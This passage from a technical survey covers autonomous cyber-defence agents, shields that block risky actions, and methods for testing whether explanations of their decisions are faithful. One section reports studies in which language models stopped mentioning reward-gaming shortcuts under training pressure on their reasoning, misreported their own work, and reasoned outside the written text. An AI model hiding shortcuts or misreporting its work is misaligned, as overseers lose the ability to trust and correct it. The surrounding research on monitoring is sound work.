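The paper reports that the tree's average reward was 39% better than that of Cardiffuni, the winner of CAGE 2, against an attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. Cardiffuni identifies the attacker in the first three steps and does not update that identification later. It averaged −32.03 over 1,000 episodes, and the tree averaged −19.56. A version that received the exact moment of each switch from the simulator averaged −17.84, so the learned classifier achieved 88% of that version's gain over Cardiffuni.

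The tree did slightly worse than Cardiffuni against attackers that kept to one strategy. The gain therefore comes from reconsidering the strategy, which a defender could also do without a tree. Potteiger and colleagues say the tree explains the defender's operations, because software can draw it and highlight each node as it runs. They did not test whether people diagnose mistakes better with that drawing.

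The classifier has only two labels, and neither means "no attacker". On a healthy network it would still output one of them, and the tree would pass control to a policy trained only under attack.

### Situations missing from the training data

A neural leaf may choose badly in a situation that never arose in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) added a monitor for such situations to the tree. They ran the defender against each attacker for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and recorded every transition, which consists of an observation, the defender's action and the next observation. While the defender runs, a new condition in the tree looks up the latest transition in this record. They call the lookup a probabilistic neural network, but it works much like a table of counts. A reviewer can check its result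 by searching the record for the same transition.

The monitor flags a transition if its frequency in the training data is at or below a threshold. With the threshold at zero, it flags only transitions that never occurred there. In 1,000 test episodes against each attacker, this setting flagged at least one transition in 15 episodes against Meander and in one against B-line. With the threshold at 0.00001, the monitor did so in all 1,000 against Meander and in 782 against B-line, so the researchers kept the threshold at zero.

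Samaddar and colleagues argue that an agent should hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, but their tree restores the affected machine automatically, whether or not an attacker is on it. On a working network, new software could produce unfamiliar transitions, and the monitor would then wipe healthy machines. A team that adopts the monitor should make it alert a person instead.

When the attacker switched from Meander to B-line, the monitor flagged the change at the next step. The defender restored the machine and changed strategy one step later, and no episode had more than two unfamiliar transitions. Without the Restore, unfamiliar transitions continued even after the change of strategy. To represent an unknown attacker, the researchers removed everything the defender had learned about B-line, and the number of unfamiliar transitions rose sharply. If each one triggers a Restore, the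 defender will wipe the most machines when its training is least relevant. The paper doesn't report how many of these Restores were used on compromised machines.

### Inferring the attacker's actions

A reviewer also needs to know what the attacker did. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) adds leaves that estimate this at every step. One neural network takes two consecutive observations and the defender's action, and produces a short code for what the attacker did between them. It is trained together with a second network that predicts the later observation from the code. Further networks learn to reproduce the code and translate it into a named action, a subnet and a machine. Training the translation requires the attacker's true actions, which the researchers took from the simulator.

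| Attacker | Accuracy by subnet | Accuracy by machine |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 99.82% | 95.28% |
| Meander | 97.49% | 77.71% |
| Meander, then B-line | 95.85% | 83.83% |

A reviewer could use these estimates as a draft timeline of the attack. Against Meander, if errors were independent, the timeline would have the right machine three times in a row only 47% of the time, but it could still show the reviewer where to look. In 100 episodes with B-line, the attacker had full control of at least one machine on 903 of the 10,000 steps, and the most frequent estimate for those steps was an attempt to break into one particular enterprise server.

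The neural networks were trained only on episodes with an active attacker, and the five actions they can output do not include doing nothing. They may therefore report an attack on a healthy computer network, which would make a needless Restore look justified. A reviewer should treat the draft as leads to check against disk copies and logs.

### Attackers with new abilities

The latest paper in this series, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), uses a behavior tree to train attackers. It gives the CAGE 2 attacker two new abilities, flooding a machine with traffic and breaking in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. The tree divides the attack into stages, such as reaching the enterprise subnet, and rewards the attacker for progress through them.

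With both abilities, the trained attacker disrupted the operational server on 63% of steps against KEEP, which averaged −894.1. After further training against this attacker, KEEP averaged −39.7 and the disruptions stopped, but KEEP's results against B-line and Meander became slightly worse.

This retraining makes the defender more robust, but KEEP is a graph neural network, so its decisions are no easier to interpret. Retraining may also make needless Restores more common. After KEEP trained against attackers limited to the stealthy break-in, its average score against B-line fell from −14.9 to −24.9. Up to ten extra Restores per episode could account for the difference, but the paper doesn't report Restore counts.

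Cardiffuni did badly even without the new abilities. B-line and Meander never disrupted the operational server, but an attacker trained with the tree disrupted it on 66% of steps. The attacker may have learned to exploit the written rule Cardiffuni uses to choose between its policies, though Potteiger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Permitted steps in C-MADF

The tree's conditions select a branch, but they do not require any evidence before a Restore. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes C-MADF, a framework that does require evidence. C-MADF learns a graph of causes and effects from past monitoring data and combines it with a written list of investigation stages to produce a second graph of the permitted steps between stages. An agent cannot, for example, go from "initial alert"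 to "threat mitigated" without collecting evidence.

Two learned policies then choose among the permitted actions. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats and the other mainly for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. If they disagree too much, a person decides. A person also decides if an explainability score is too low:

score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

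Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Clarity is high when a few inputs account for most of the decision and small changes to the input don't alter the ranking of actions. Completeness is high when the agent has encountered many similar situations and a variety of inputs contributed to the decision. Confidence is high when one action ranks clearly above the others and the two policies agree.

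Clarity and completeness partly conflict, because depending on few inputs raises a decision's clarity, while variety raises its completeness. High values can also offset a low one. With equal weights, a clarity of 0.95, a completeness of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.40 give a score of 0.75. If the threshold were 0.7, the agent would act alone despite its low confidence, unless the separate limit on disagreement stopped it. The score also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do, so an agent would need the same score to wipe a laptop as to wipe the order server.

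Errors in the learned graph can lead it to permit wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that if at most a share ρ of steps at each point are wrongly permitted, the expected number of such steps in an incident of T steps is at most ρT. With ρ at 2% and 20 steps, this limit is 0.4 per incident. They stress that this is not a proof of safety. The graph also cannot guarantee that the evidence is true. An agent could pass through the evidence stage with a false alert, and the log would still show a correct sequence.

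### What a recorded dataset can show

Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of normal and attack traffic recorded from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. Every system in the test had to label each case as an attack or benign.

| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 99.7% | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Best of three published detectors | 98.5% | 94.1% | 8.4% |
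| C-MADF without the causal graph | 90.3% | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the cautious policy | 96.3% | 96.3% | 21.2% |

The causal graph clearly matters in this design. Without it, C-MADF did far worse than ordinary detectors, so part of the graph's contribution is only to make up for a weakness in the rest of the system.

These rates count wrong labels, not wrong responses. As in a replay, the recorded events stay the same whatever the agent does, so the traffic still includes a machine after the agent isolates it. The test therefore cannot show whether a response stopped the attack, how long a service was down or how the attacker reacted.

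As with recovery actions, precision depends on the mix of cases. The published rates imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks. On a working network, attacks could be as rare as one case in 1,000. The same recall and false-positive rate would then give a precision of about 5%, meaning that about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

The researchers report that high explainability scores coincided with strong evidence and agreement between the policies. The score is partly calculated from agreement, so part of this result follows from the formula. The researchers call their own evidence preliminary and propose measuring how quickly operators decide and how often they overrule the agent.

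### Responses that account for risk

Grov, Halvorsen and colleagues (2024), in *On the use of neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks*, argued that the choice of response should take account of the risk and impact of both acting and doing nothing. They also argued that an analyst should be able to understand what the response will do and why it suits the problem. They called this unsolved and proposed reinforcement learning with a reasoning component as a promising approach. They warned that an organisation's requirements are difficult to work out and to write in a form software can use.

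Their two experiments concern detection and analysis, not responses. In one, they gave a neural network a written rule that traffic not involving a web server cannot be a web attack. This cut the share of benign traffic that the network wrongly flagged by more than half, from 8.4% to 3.7%. The share of password-guessing attacks that it found also fell, from 68.6% to 62.2%.

Later systems cover parts of the proposal. C-MADF's training reward penalises disruption, but nobody has measured its responses. Other researchers have built software that blocks forbidden actions. No published study appears to have tested, on a working network, a defender that weighs the harm of stopping a named business process.

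### Rules that protect a critical process

A shield is software that checks each action a policy proposes and blocks or changes it if it breaks a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the shield can be a mask, which marks each action as allowed (1) or forbidden (0). The software then rescales the remaining probabilities:

new p(a) = m(a) × p(a) ÷ Σ m(b) × p(b)

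Here p(a) is the policy's probability for action a, m(a) is the mask's value for it, and the sum covers all actions b. In the wholesaler's first incident, the policy gave Restore 62%, Analyse 21%, waiting 9% and Remove 8%. If a mask had forbidden Restore on the order server, Analyse would have risen to 55%, waiting to 24% and Remove to 21%. The mask would have prevented that Restore but made Remove more than twice as likely, and on a real server Remove could also stop the order program. The rule therefore has to cover every action that can stop the process, including actions on the database and login servers it depends on.

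*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) used action masks in a simulator of a ship's control system. The software reads its masking rules from a configuration file, which a reviewer could read too. In the hardest setting, masking improved the average reward from −2.791 to −0.743. But this mask covered only invalid actions, and the researchers left safety-critical rules for future work. The software also makes forbidden actions extremely unlikely rather than impossible, so a rule that protects a critical process needs a separate check on the final command.

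Software can also calculate which actions to permit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the risk of every action in every situation and masks the dangerous ones, which its developers demonstrate in small grid worlds. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, apply a related method to network defence. They treat the attack as a turn-based game and first mark every state that breaks the rule. They then mark every state where it is the attacker's turn and at least one move leads to a marked state, and every state where it is the defender's turn and all moves do. They repeat this until no more states qualify. From any unmarked state, the defender can keep to the rule indefinitely by moving to another unmarked state each turn.

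All five versions of the test network passed the check, which means the defender could always follow the rule. But on average, 22.7% of machines were clean in one version and 80.7% in another, so a network can pass and still be in poor condition.

The method also assumes that the defender can observe the full state of the network. Enforcing a rule such as "never restore a clean server" requires the same, so no shield can do it reliably from alerts alone. "Never stop the order program" is easier to enforce, because the shield needs only the command and an accurate list of what the program runs on.

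An absolute ban can also do harm, because it forbids a Restore of the order server even when the probability of compromise is above the wholesaler's threshold of 21.25%. A rule that sends the decision to a person does less harm when the attack is real, as long as someone answers quickly.

### Tracing a wrong Restore

Suppose the wholesaler installs a defender with a behaviour tree like the one from 2024, plus the check for unfamiliar transitions. The wholesaler also adds a condition to the mitigation branch so that any command targeting a server on a protected list waits for a person's approval. In March the company moves its order program from server 4 to server 9, but nobody updates the list. In June an administrator's inventory tool scans several machines, and the defender wipes server 9.

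| Node | Result | Values in the log | What investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: transition seen in training? | Success | 212 earlier cases | Correct |
| Condition: keep current strategy? | Failure | Attacker label changed from Meander to B-line | No attacker was present |
| Learned leaf: choose an action | Success | B-line policy, Restore server 9, 58% | Wrong action |
| Condition: mitigation chosen? | Success | Restore is a mitigation | Correct |
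| Condition: target unprotected? | Success | Server 9 is not on list version 31 | Wrong, because the list is out of date |
| Action: send command | Success | Restore server 9, 11:05 | Matches the choice |

The log records the mitigation branch, the condition that let the command through and the neural network that proposed it. The reviewer can find the outdated entry within minutes by comparing the list with the company's current inventory. A replay with a corrected list stops at the approval step. In another replay, the reviewer keeps the Meander label and the probability of restoring server 9 falls to 6%, so the false label also contributed.

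Most of the nodes returned "success", including the two that went wrong. In a behaviour tree, "success" means a check passed or an action finished, whether or not the decision was right. A reviewer who searched the log for failures would find only the change of strategy, which is routine.

The trace ends at the learned leaf. It contains the probability of 58% but not the reason the B-line policy preferred wiping server 9 to analysing it. Attribution methods such as SHAP might help explain that preference.

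### How the trace and the rule fail

A fault in the tree can defeat the rule, the trace or both.

| Fault | Effect on the rule | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule, such as a ban on Restore that omits Remove | The harmful action runs | Every node works as designed, so the reviewer has to question the rule itself |
| Outdated asset list | The rule protects the old server and not the new one | The fault is visible if the log includes the version of the list |
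| Opaque leaf | None on listed targets, because the check doesn't depend on the leaf's reasons | The reviewer can see what the leaf chose but not why |

A team can reduce the danger of an outdated list by treating every machine not on it as protected. Server 9 would then have been safe, but a person would have to approve actions on every new laptop until someone added it to the list, which would give an attacker on such a laptop more time.

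Testing such a rule is much easier than testing a neural policy. Trials can only put an upper limit on a neural policy's error rate, but if a rule depends only on the command and the list, the team can test every command against the list. In CAGE 2, this takes 145 checks, one for each action, and the team can repeat them whenever the list changes. The checks confirm that the shield enforces the list as written. To find out whether the list is complete, the team still has to stop each supporting service in a trial and see whether customers can place orders.

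## Explaining neural defenders and testing the explanations

In the wholesaler's third incident, the trace ended at a neural network that gave restoring server 9 a probability of 58%. Explanation methods are meant to show why a network produced such a number, without replacing the network. Suppose the administrator's inventory tool had set off two alerts on server 9 just before the Restore, one for a scan and one for a remote login. Each method would give the reviewer different information about the decision.

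| Method | Question it answers | What the reviewer might get |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs raised the probability of this action? | Scan alert 29 points, login alert 19 points |
| Subgraph explanation | Which programs, files and connections mattered? | Inventory tool → remote login → server 9 |
| Copied decision tree | What rule does the policy seem to follow? | Restore any server that has both alerts |
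| Generated report | What happened, in plain language? | A short timeline with a reason for the Restore |

All four can sound convincing and still be wrong about what caused the decision. An explanation is faithful only if it names the actual cause.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

The quickest form of feature attribution alters one input very slightly and measures how much the action's probability changes. SHAP, which Foley and colleagues used alongside their feature ablation, compares the network's output with and without each input, for every combination of the other inputs, and averages the differences.

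Suppose the probability that the agent chooses Restore for server 9 is 10% with neither alert, 30% with only the scan alert, 20% with only the login alert and 58% with both. The scan alert adds 20 points without the login alert and 38 with it, so its share is the average, 29 points. The login alert adds 10 points without the scan alert and 28 with it, so its share is 19 points. The two shares add up to the 48-point difference between 10% and 58%.

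These shares do not measure how much the probability would change if an alert were removed. Removing the scan alert would have lowered it by 38 points, which differs from that alert's share because the two alerts reinforce each other. To find out what would have prevented the Restore, a reviewer should rerun the policy without the alert.

With 40 inputs there are about a trillion combinations, so the software tries a sample of them and fills in the "absent" inputs from background examples. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) used 200 background examples to explain a defender of vehicle networks in 80 test cases. When the defender believed that an attacker was trying to deceive it, that belief weighed strongly against escalating the response. This is sensible, but attribution cannot show whether the belief was correct.

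### Finding the events behind an alert

Some defenders work from a provenance graph, a record of which program started, read or contacted what. A subgraph explanation picks out the small part of this graph that mattered to the network's prediction. The usual software gives every node and link a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights until the heavily weighted part is enough to reproduce the prediction. *PROVEX* (2025) gives an example in which the analyst sees a highlighted link from a web server to a command shell, with a note that the system had never observed it before. An analyst can check this link against the machine's own logs, which is much harder to do with a list of numerical inputs.

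*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) combines this method with two kinds of attribution. Its defender summarises a provenance graph, estimates which stage an attack has reached and chooses a response, such as isolating a machine. The explanation consists of a subgraph that supports the estimated stage, the moments that most influenced that estimate, and the values to which the chosen action was most sensitive.

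Only the last of these concerns the action itself. The subgraph could explain why the defender inferred that an attacker was moving between machines, but not why it isolated a whole machine instead of blocking one connection. The values used to choose the action come from the network's internal memory, where they have no labels an analyst would recognise.

DeepXplain also uses its explanations in training. The defender loses reward when its actions depend on something other than the evidence in the explanation, and gains a little for a high "explanation confidence". Phan and Bauschert tested it on a four-zone network with emulated attacks and ordinary background activity, and averaged the results over 10 runs. DeepXplain stopped 89.6% of attacks before they reached critical stages such as data theft, compared with 84.7% for the same defender trained without explanations. They did not report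 how often either version isolated a healthy machine.

| Measure of the explanations | Added after training | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation confidence (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Fidelity (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Share of the graph needed (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The gain in confidence is weak evidence because training rewarded that score. Without the reward, confidence fell to 0.74 but the accuracy of the stage estimates barely changed. The score also gives a weight of 0.4 to the share of total importance that the subgraph covers. The software always keeps enough nodes to cover at least 90%, so even a poor explanation gets at least 0.36.

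Fidelity is more informative. It measures how far the network's confidence in its prediction falls when the software removes the evidence named in the explanation, and training did not directly reward fidelity. But Phan and Bauschert do not report separate results for predicting the attack stage and choosing an action, and someone reviewing a wrong isolation needs the results for actions.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

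A reviewer may also want to know whether a defender would make the same mistake elsewhere. One approach is to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an action, to imitate the neural policy. The team records what the policy does in many situations and fits a tree to the record. When the tree acts, its small mistakes lead it into situations missing from the record. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses DAgger, which lets the tree act, adds to the record what the original policy would have done in the situations the tree reached, and fits the tree again.

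The usual measure of success is

fidelity = situations where tree and policy choose the same action ÷ all situations tested

The tree must be tested on situations that it did not train on. This fidelity measures agreement between two policies, which is different from what DeepXplain's fidelity measures.

A decision tree that closely copies a neural policy may be too big to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with 15 levels had about 1,800 questions each, and trees with 20 levels had about 4,200. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that deeper trees match the original policy more closely but are harder to read. Size matters less when reviewing a single incident, because each decision in a 15-level tree passes through at most 15 of the roughly 1,800 questions.

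High agreement can also be meaningless. The noise-trained defender in the Swedish experiment waited 94% of the time, so a tree that always predicted "wait" would agree with it just as often and explain none of its shutdowns. A team should calculate agreement separately for each disruptive action.

Agreement between a copy and its original also doesn't show how well the copy performs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) copied policies that play video games. One copy chose the same action as its original 82.9% of the time but played badly, while another agreed only 54.7% of the time and slightly outperformed its original. The second copy would be less useful for reviewing its original's decisions, despite playing better, because its rules led to a different action almost half the time.

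Nyberg and colleagues tried to copy one of their neural defenders into a decision tree, but failed for a reason that would affect many graph-based defenders. The neural policy receives only each machine's type and its relations to other things on the network, so it cannot distinguish two machines of the same type unless their relations differ. The tree's inputs were facts about particular named machines. It could learn a rule such as "if there is an alert on the machine called files, shut it down", but not the general rule that the policy applies to any machine in that position. If someone added a machine, the policy could still act on it, but the tree would contain no test involving it. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that inductive logic programming, which learns general rules from examples, might extract a readable version of the policy, but they did not try it.

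### Incident reports in plain language

A language model can turn all this material into a few paragraphs for an analyst. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) builds such a system on top of DeepXplain. The system converts the estimated attack stage, the subgraph, the key times and the reason for the action into text fields, and instructs a language model to write a report from those fields alone. Software then splits the report into separate claims and checks each one against the fields. If the fields support fewer than 80% of the claims, the model rewrites the report.

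| Reporting method | Supported claims | Reports with invented events | Reports with missing key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Language model without the fields or checks | 68% | 21.4% | not given |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% | not given |

The error rates come from an analysis of 200 reports. DeepFaith also gave the wrong reason for the defender's action 7.5% of the time.

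Phan and colleagues call the share of supported claims "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with the record, which includes the defender's own conclusions. If the defender mistakes an inventory scan for an attack, a report that repeats the mistake can score 100%.

The check is lenient even by its own measure. In the worked example, a report passed with a score of 0.83, so about one claim in six had no support. At DeepFaith's average of 92%, a report with ten claims would have a 57% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim if errors were independent. A reviewer should be able to click on each claim to see the log entry behind it.

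### Testing whether an explanation names the cause

Suppose the wholesaler's reviewer has two explanations for the Restore of server 9. The first, from attribution, is the scan and login alerts. The second, from a generated report, is a connection to an unfamiliar outside address. That connection happened (it was a software update), so the report would pass a check against the record. The reviewer finds out which explanation is faithful by changing the recorded input and rerunning the policy.

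| Change to the recorded input | Probability of restoring server 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Remove both alerts | 10% |
| Remove the outside connection | 57% |
| Keep both alerts and replace everything else with values from a quiet hour | 54% |
| Remove two other inputs at random, averaged over 100 draws | 56% |

Removing the evidence named in the attribution lowers the probability by 48 points, while changing nearly everything the attribution omits lowers it by only 4. The report fails both tests, because the connection it names accounts for 1 point and the alerts it omits account for 48. The reviewer should compare probabilities, as here, rather than single random draws. It also helps to set the pass criteria beforehand, for instance that the named evidence must account for at least half of the probability and the omitted evidence for no more than 5 points.

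The random removals in the last row are a control, because any deletion can give the network unfamiliar inputs. Replacing values with ones from a real quiet hour reduces this problem.

The reviewer should then repeat the explanation on nearly identical inputs, such as 50 copies of the incident in which the alerts arrive a few seconds earlier or later. If the policy still gives Restore a probability of about 58% every time but the explanation attributes the choice to the two alerts in only 30 copies, the explanation is too unstable to use as evidence. Some instability may come from the explanation software, since SHAP's random sampling can change the shares it assigns to the inputs even when the inputs are unchanged. An explanation that attributes the choice to the same cause in all 50 copies can still be wrong.

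The most convincing test uses a fault that the team has deliberately trained into the defender. The team could train a copy to restore any server that has run a backup in the past hour, then run 100 incidents in which this fault causes a Restore. For comparison, it must also explain 100 Restores by the unaltered defender, in incidents that include a recent backup. If the explanation ranks the backup first in 90 of the Restores caused by the fault and 85 of the others, it has hardly detected the fault.

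Planted faults are probably simpler than those that arise in ordinary training, so a method that finds nine in ten planted faults may do worse on the others. Even a faithful explanation can trace the agent's decision to a false alert, as it does here.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Defenders built on language models often write out their reasoning before they choose an action. This requires no extra software, and the text can influence the action because the model uses it as input. But the text may not fully explain the action, which may also depend on factors the text leaves out. In the CAGE 4 experiment by Castro and colleagues, the written reason often did not match the action that followed.

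Training can widen this gap. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, separate from any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without properly doing the task, and the share of these that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

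Over the same run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

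An organisation could easily put the same pressure on a defender. If it penalised reasoning such as "I am not sure this server is compromised", the defender might learn to leave out the doubt and wipe the server anyway. DeepXplain's training and the explainability score in C-MADF, the framework by Zhang and colleagues, also put pressure on explanations, though their explanations are calculated weights rather than sentences. DeepXplain's explanations had higher fidelity with that pressure than without it, so such pressure does not always make explanations less faithful.

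Omissions also occur without any sign of concealment. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of the language model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models misreported their own work after reasoning that contained no plan to deceive. Often the reasoning was just a remark that it was time to summarise. In future, the written text may cover less of a model's reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the written text.

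A reviewer should therefore treat written reasoning as a hypothesis and test it like any other explanation. If the defender wrote that it restored server 9 because of the outside connection, the reviewer can remove the connection from both the input and the reasoning, then let the model continue 100 times. If the model chose Restore in 90 of 100 reruns with the connection included and in 88 of 100 without it, the stated reason made little difference to the choice.

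### What studies of analysts have found

A faithful explanation is useful in a review only if it helps people reach the right diagnosis. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists common obstacles: explanations that do not fit analysts' tools, formats that do not match the concepts analysts work with, and delays during live investigations. It also covers the risks of too much trust and too much doubt.

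The largest relevant experiment directly tested whether analysts trust an AI agent too much. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own product, in which 167 security analysts judged whether reported emails were malicious. One group received the agent's verdict on each email with a brief reason, and another received no help. Microsoft planted two wrong verdicts, with plausible reasons, in each queue of 25 emails.

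When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who received its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those without it. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who received its verdict made the same mistake, compared with 48% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The second case is closer to a needless Restore, where a defender treats something healthy as compromised. The agent's reasons did not measurably help analysts notice that kind of error.

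The trial cannot show how much of this came from the reasons, because no group received verdicts without them. Some of the trust was sensible. Bono told the analysts that "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and they scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. An analyst who inspected nothing further would average 0.95 points by agreeing with a "harmless" verdict and 0.2 by rejecting it. In a post-incident review, something has already gone wrong, so a reviewer has less reason to assume that the defender was right.

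*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each style.

| Style | Correct | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| "What would change the result" | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
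| Confidence bar with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The interactive "what would change" panels made people slower but more accurate, perhaps because they encouraged people to test the AI's logic. Every participant had an explanation in every task, so the experiment does not show whether any style is better than no explanation.

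*ContextBuddy* (2025) takes another approach to excessive trust. In its user study, analysts received evidence for and against each type of intrusion, with no recommendation. A review tool could similarly list the evidence for a false alert next to the evidence for a policy fault.

None of these experiments asked security analysts to work out why an autonomous defender had made a wrong decision. Researchers have set similar tasks outside security. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) planted five faults in a training program and counted how many of them 15 specialists found with and without a diagnostic tool. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 students searched for the event that made a simulated driver change its behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned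 70 non-specialists to diagnose an agent's failures with or without explanations.

### A study that would settle it

The planted-fault experiment proposed for hierarchical logs could also test explanations. Here the team would plant one fault per incident, in the alert, policy, translation, delivery or cost function. It should also include some incidents where the defender acted correctly, so that analysts cannot assume every incident has a fault. All the analysts would receive the full decision record described earlier.

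Suppose 72 analysts each review 12 incidents, with up to 20 minutes for each. Each analyst gets five incidents with logs alone, five with logs and an explanation that names the true cause, and two with logs and a plausible explanation that names the wrong cause. The team would assign incidents to these conditions at random and vary their order. As Bono did, it should tell the analysts roughly how often the explanations are right, here about 70%. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) let participants answer that they could not tell which agent had a fault, and analysts should have that option too.

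| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of incidents where the analyst identifies both the place of the fault and its cause |
| Time | Minutes to a final answer, reported separately for right and wrong answers |
| Misplaced confidence | Share of incidents where the answer is wrong and the analyst is at least 80% sure of it |

This would give 360 reviews with logs alone, 360 with a correct explanation and 144 with a wrong one. If the reviews were independent, the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy from 60% with logs alone to 70% with correct explanations, or to about 46% with wrong ones. The study would take each analyst up to four hours.

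The two results have to be combined, because in practice a reviewer does not know which explanations are wrong. Suppose correct explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, and wrong ones lower it to 30%. If a share e of explanations is wrong, overall accuracy is

80% − e × 50 percentage points

Explanations then improve diagnosis only if fewer than 40% of them are wrong. A team can estimate this error rate, e, for its own method by planting faults, which should be as varied as those it expects to review.
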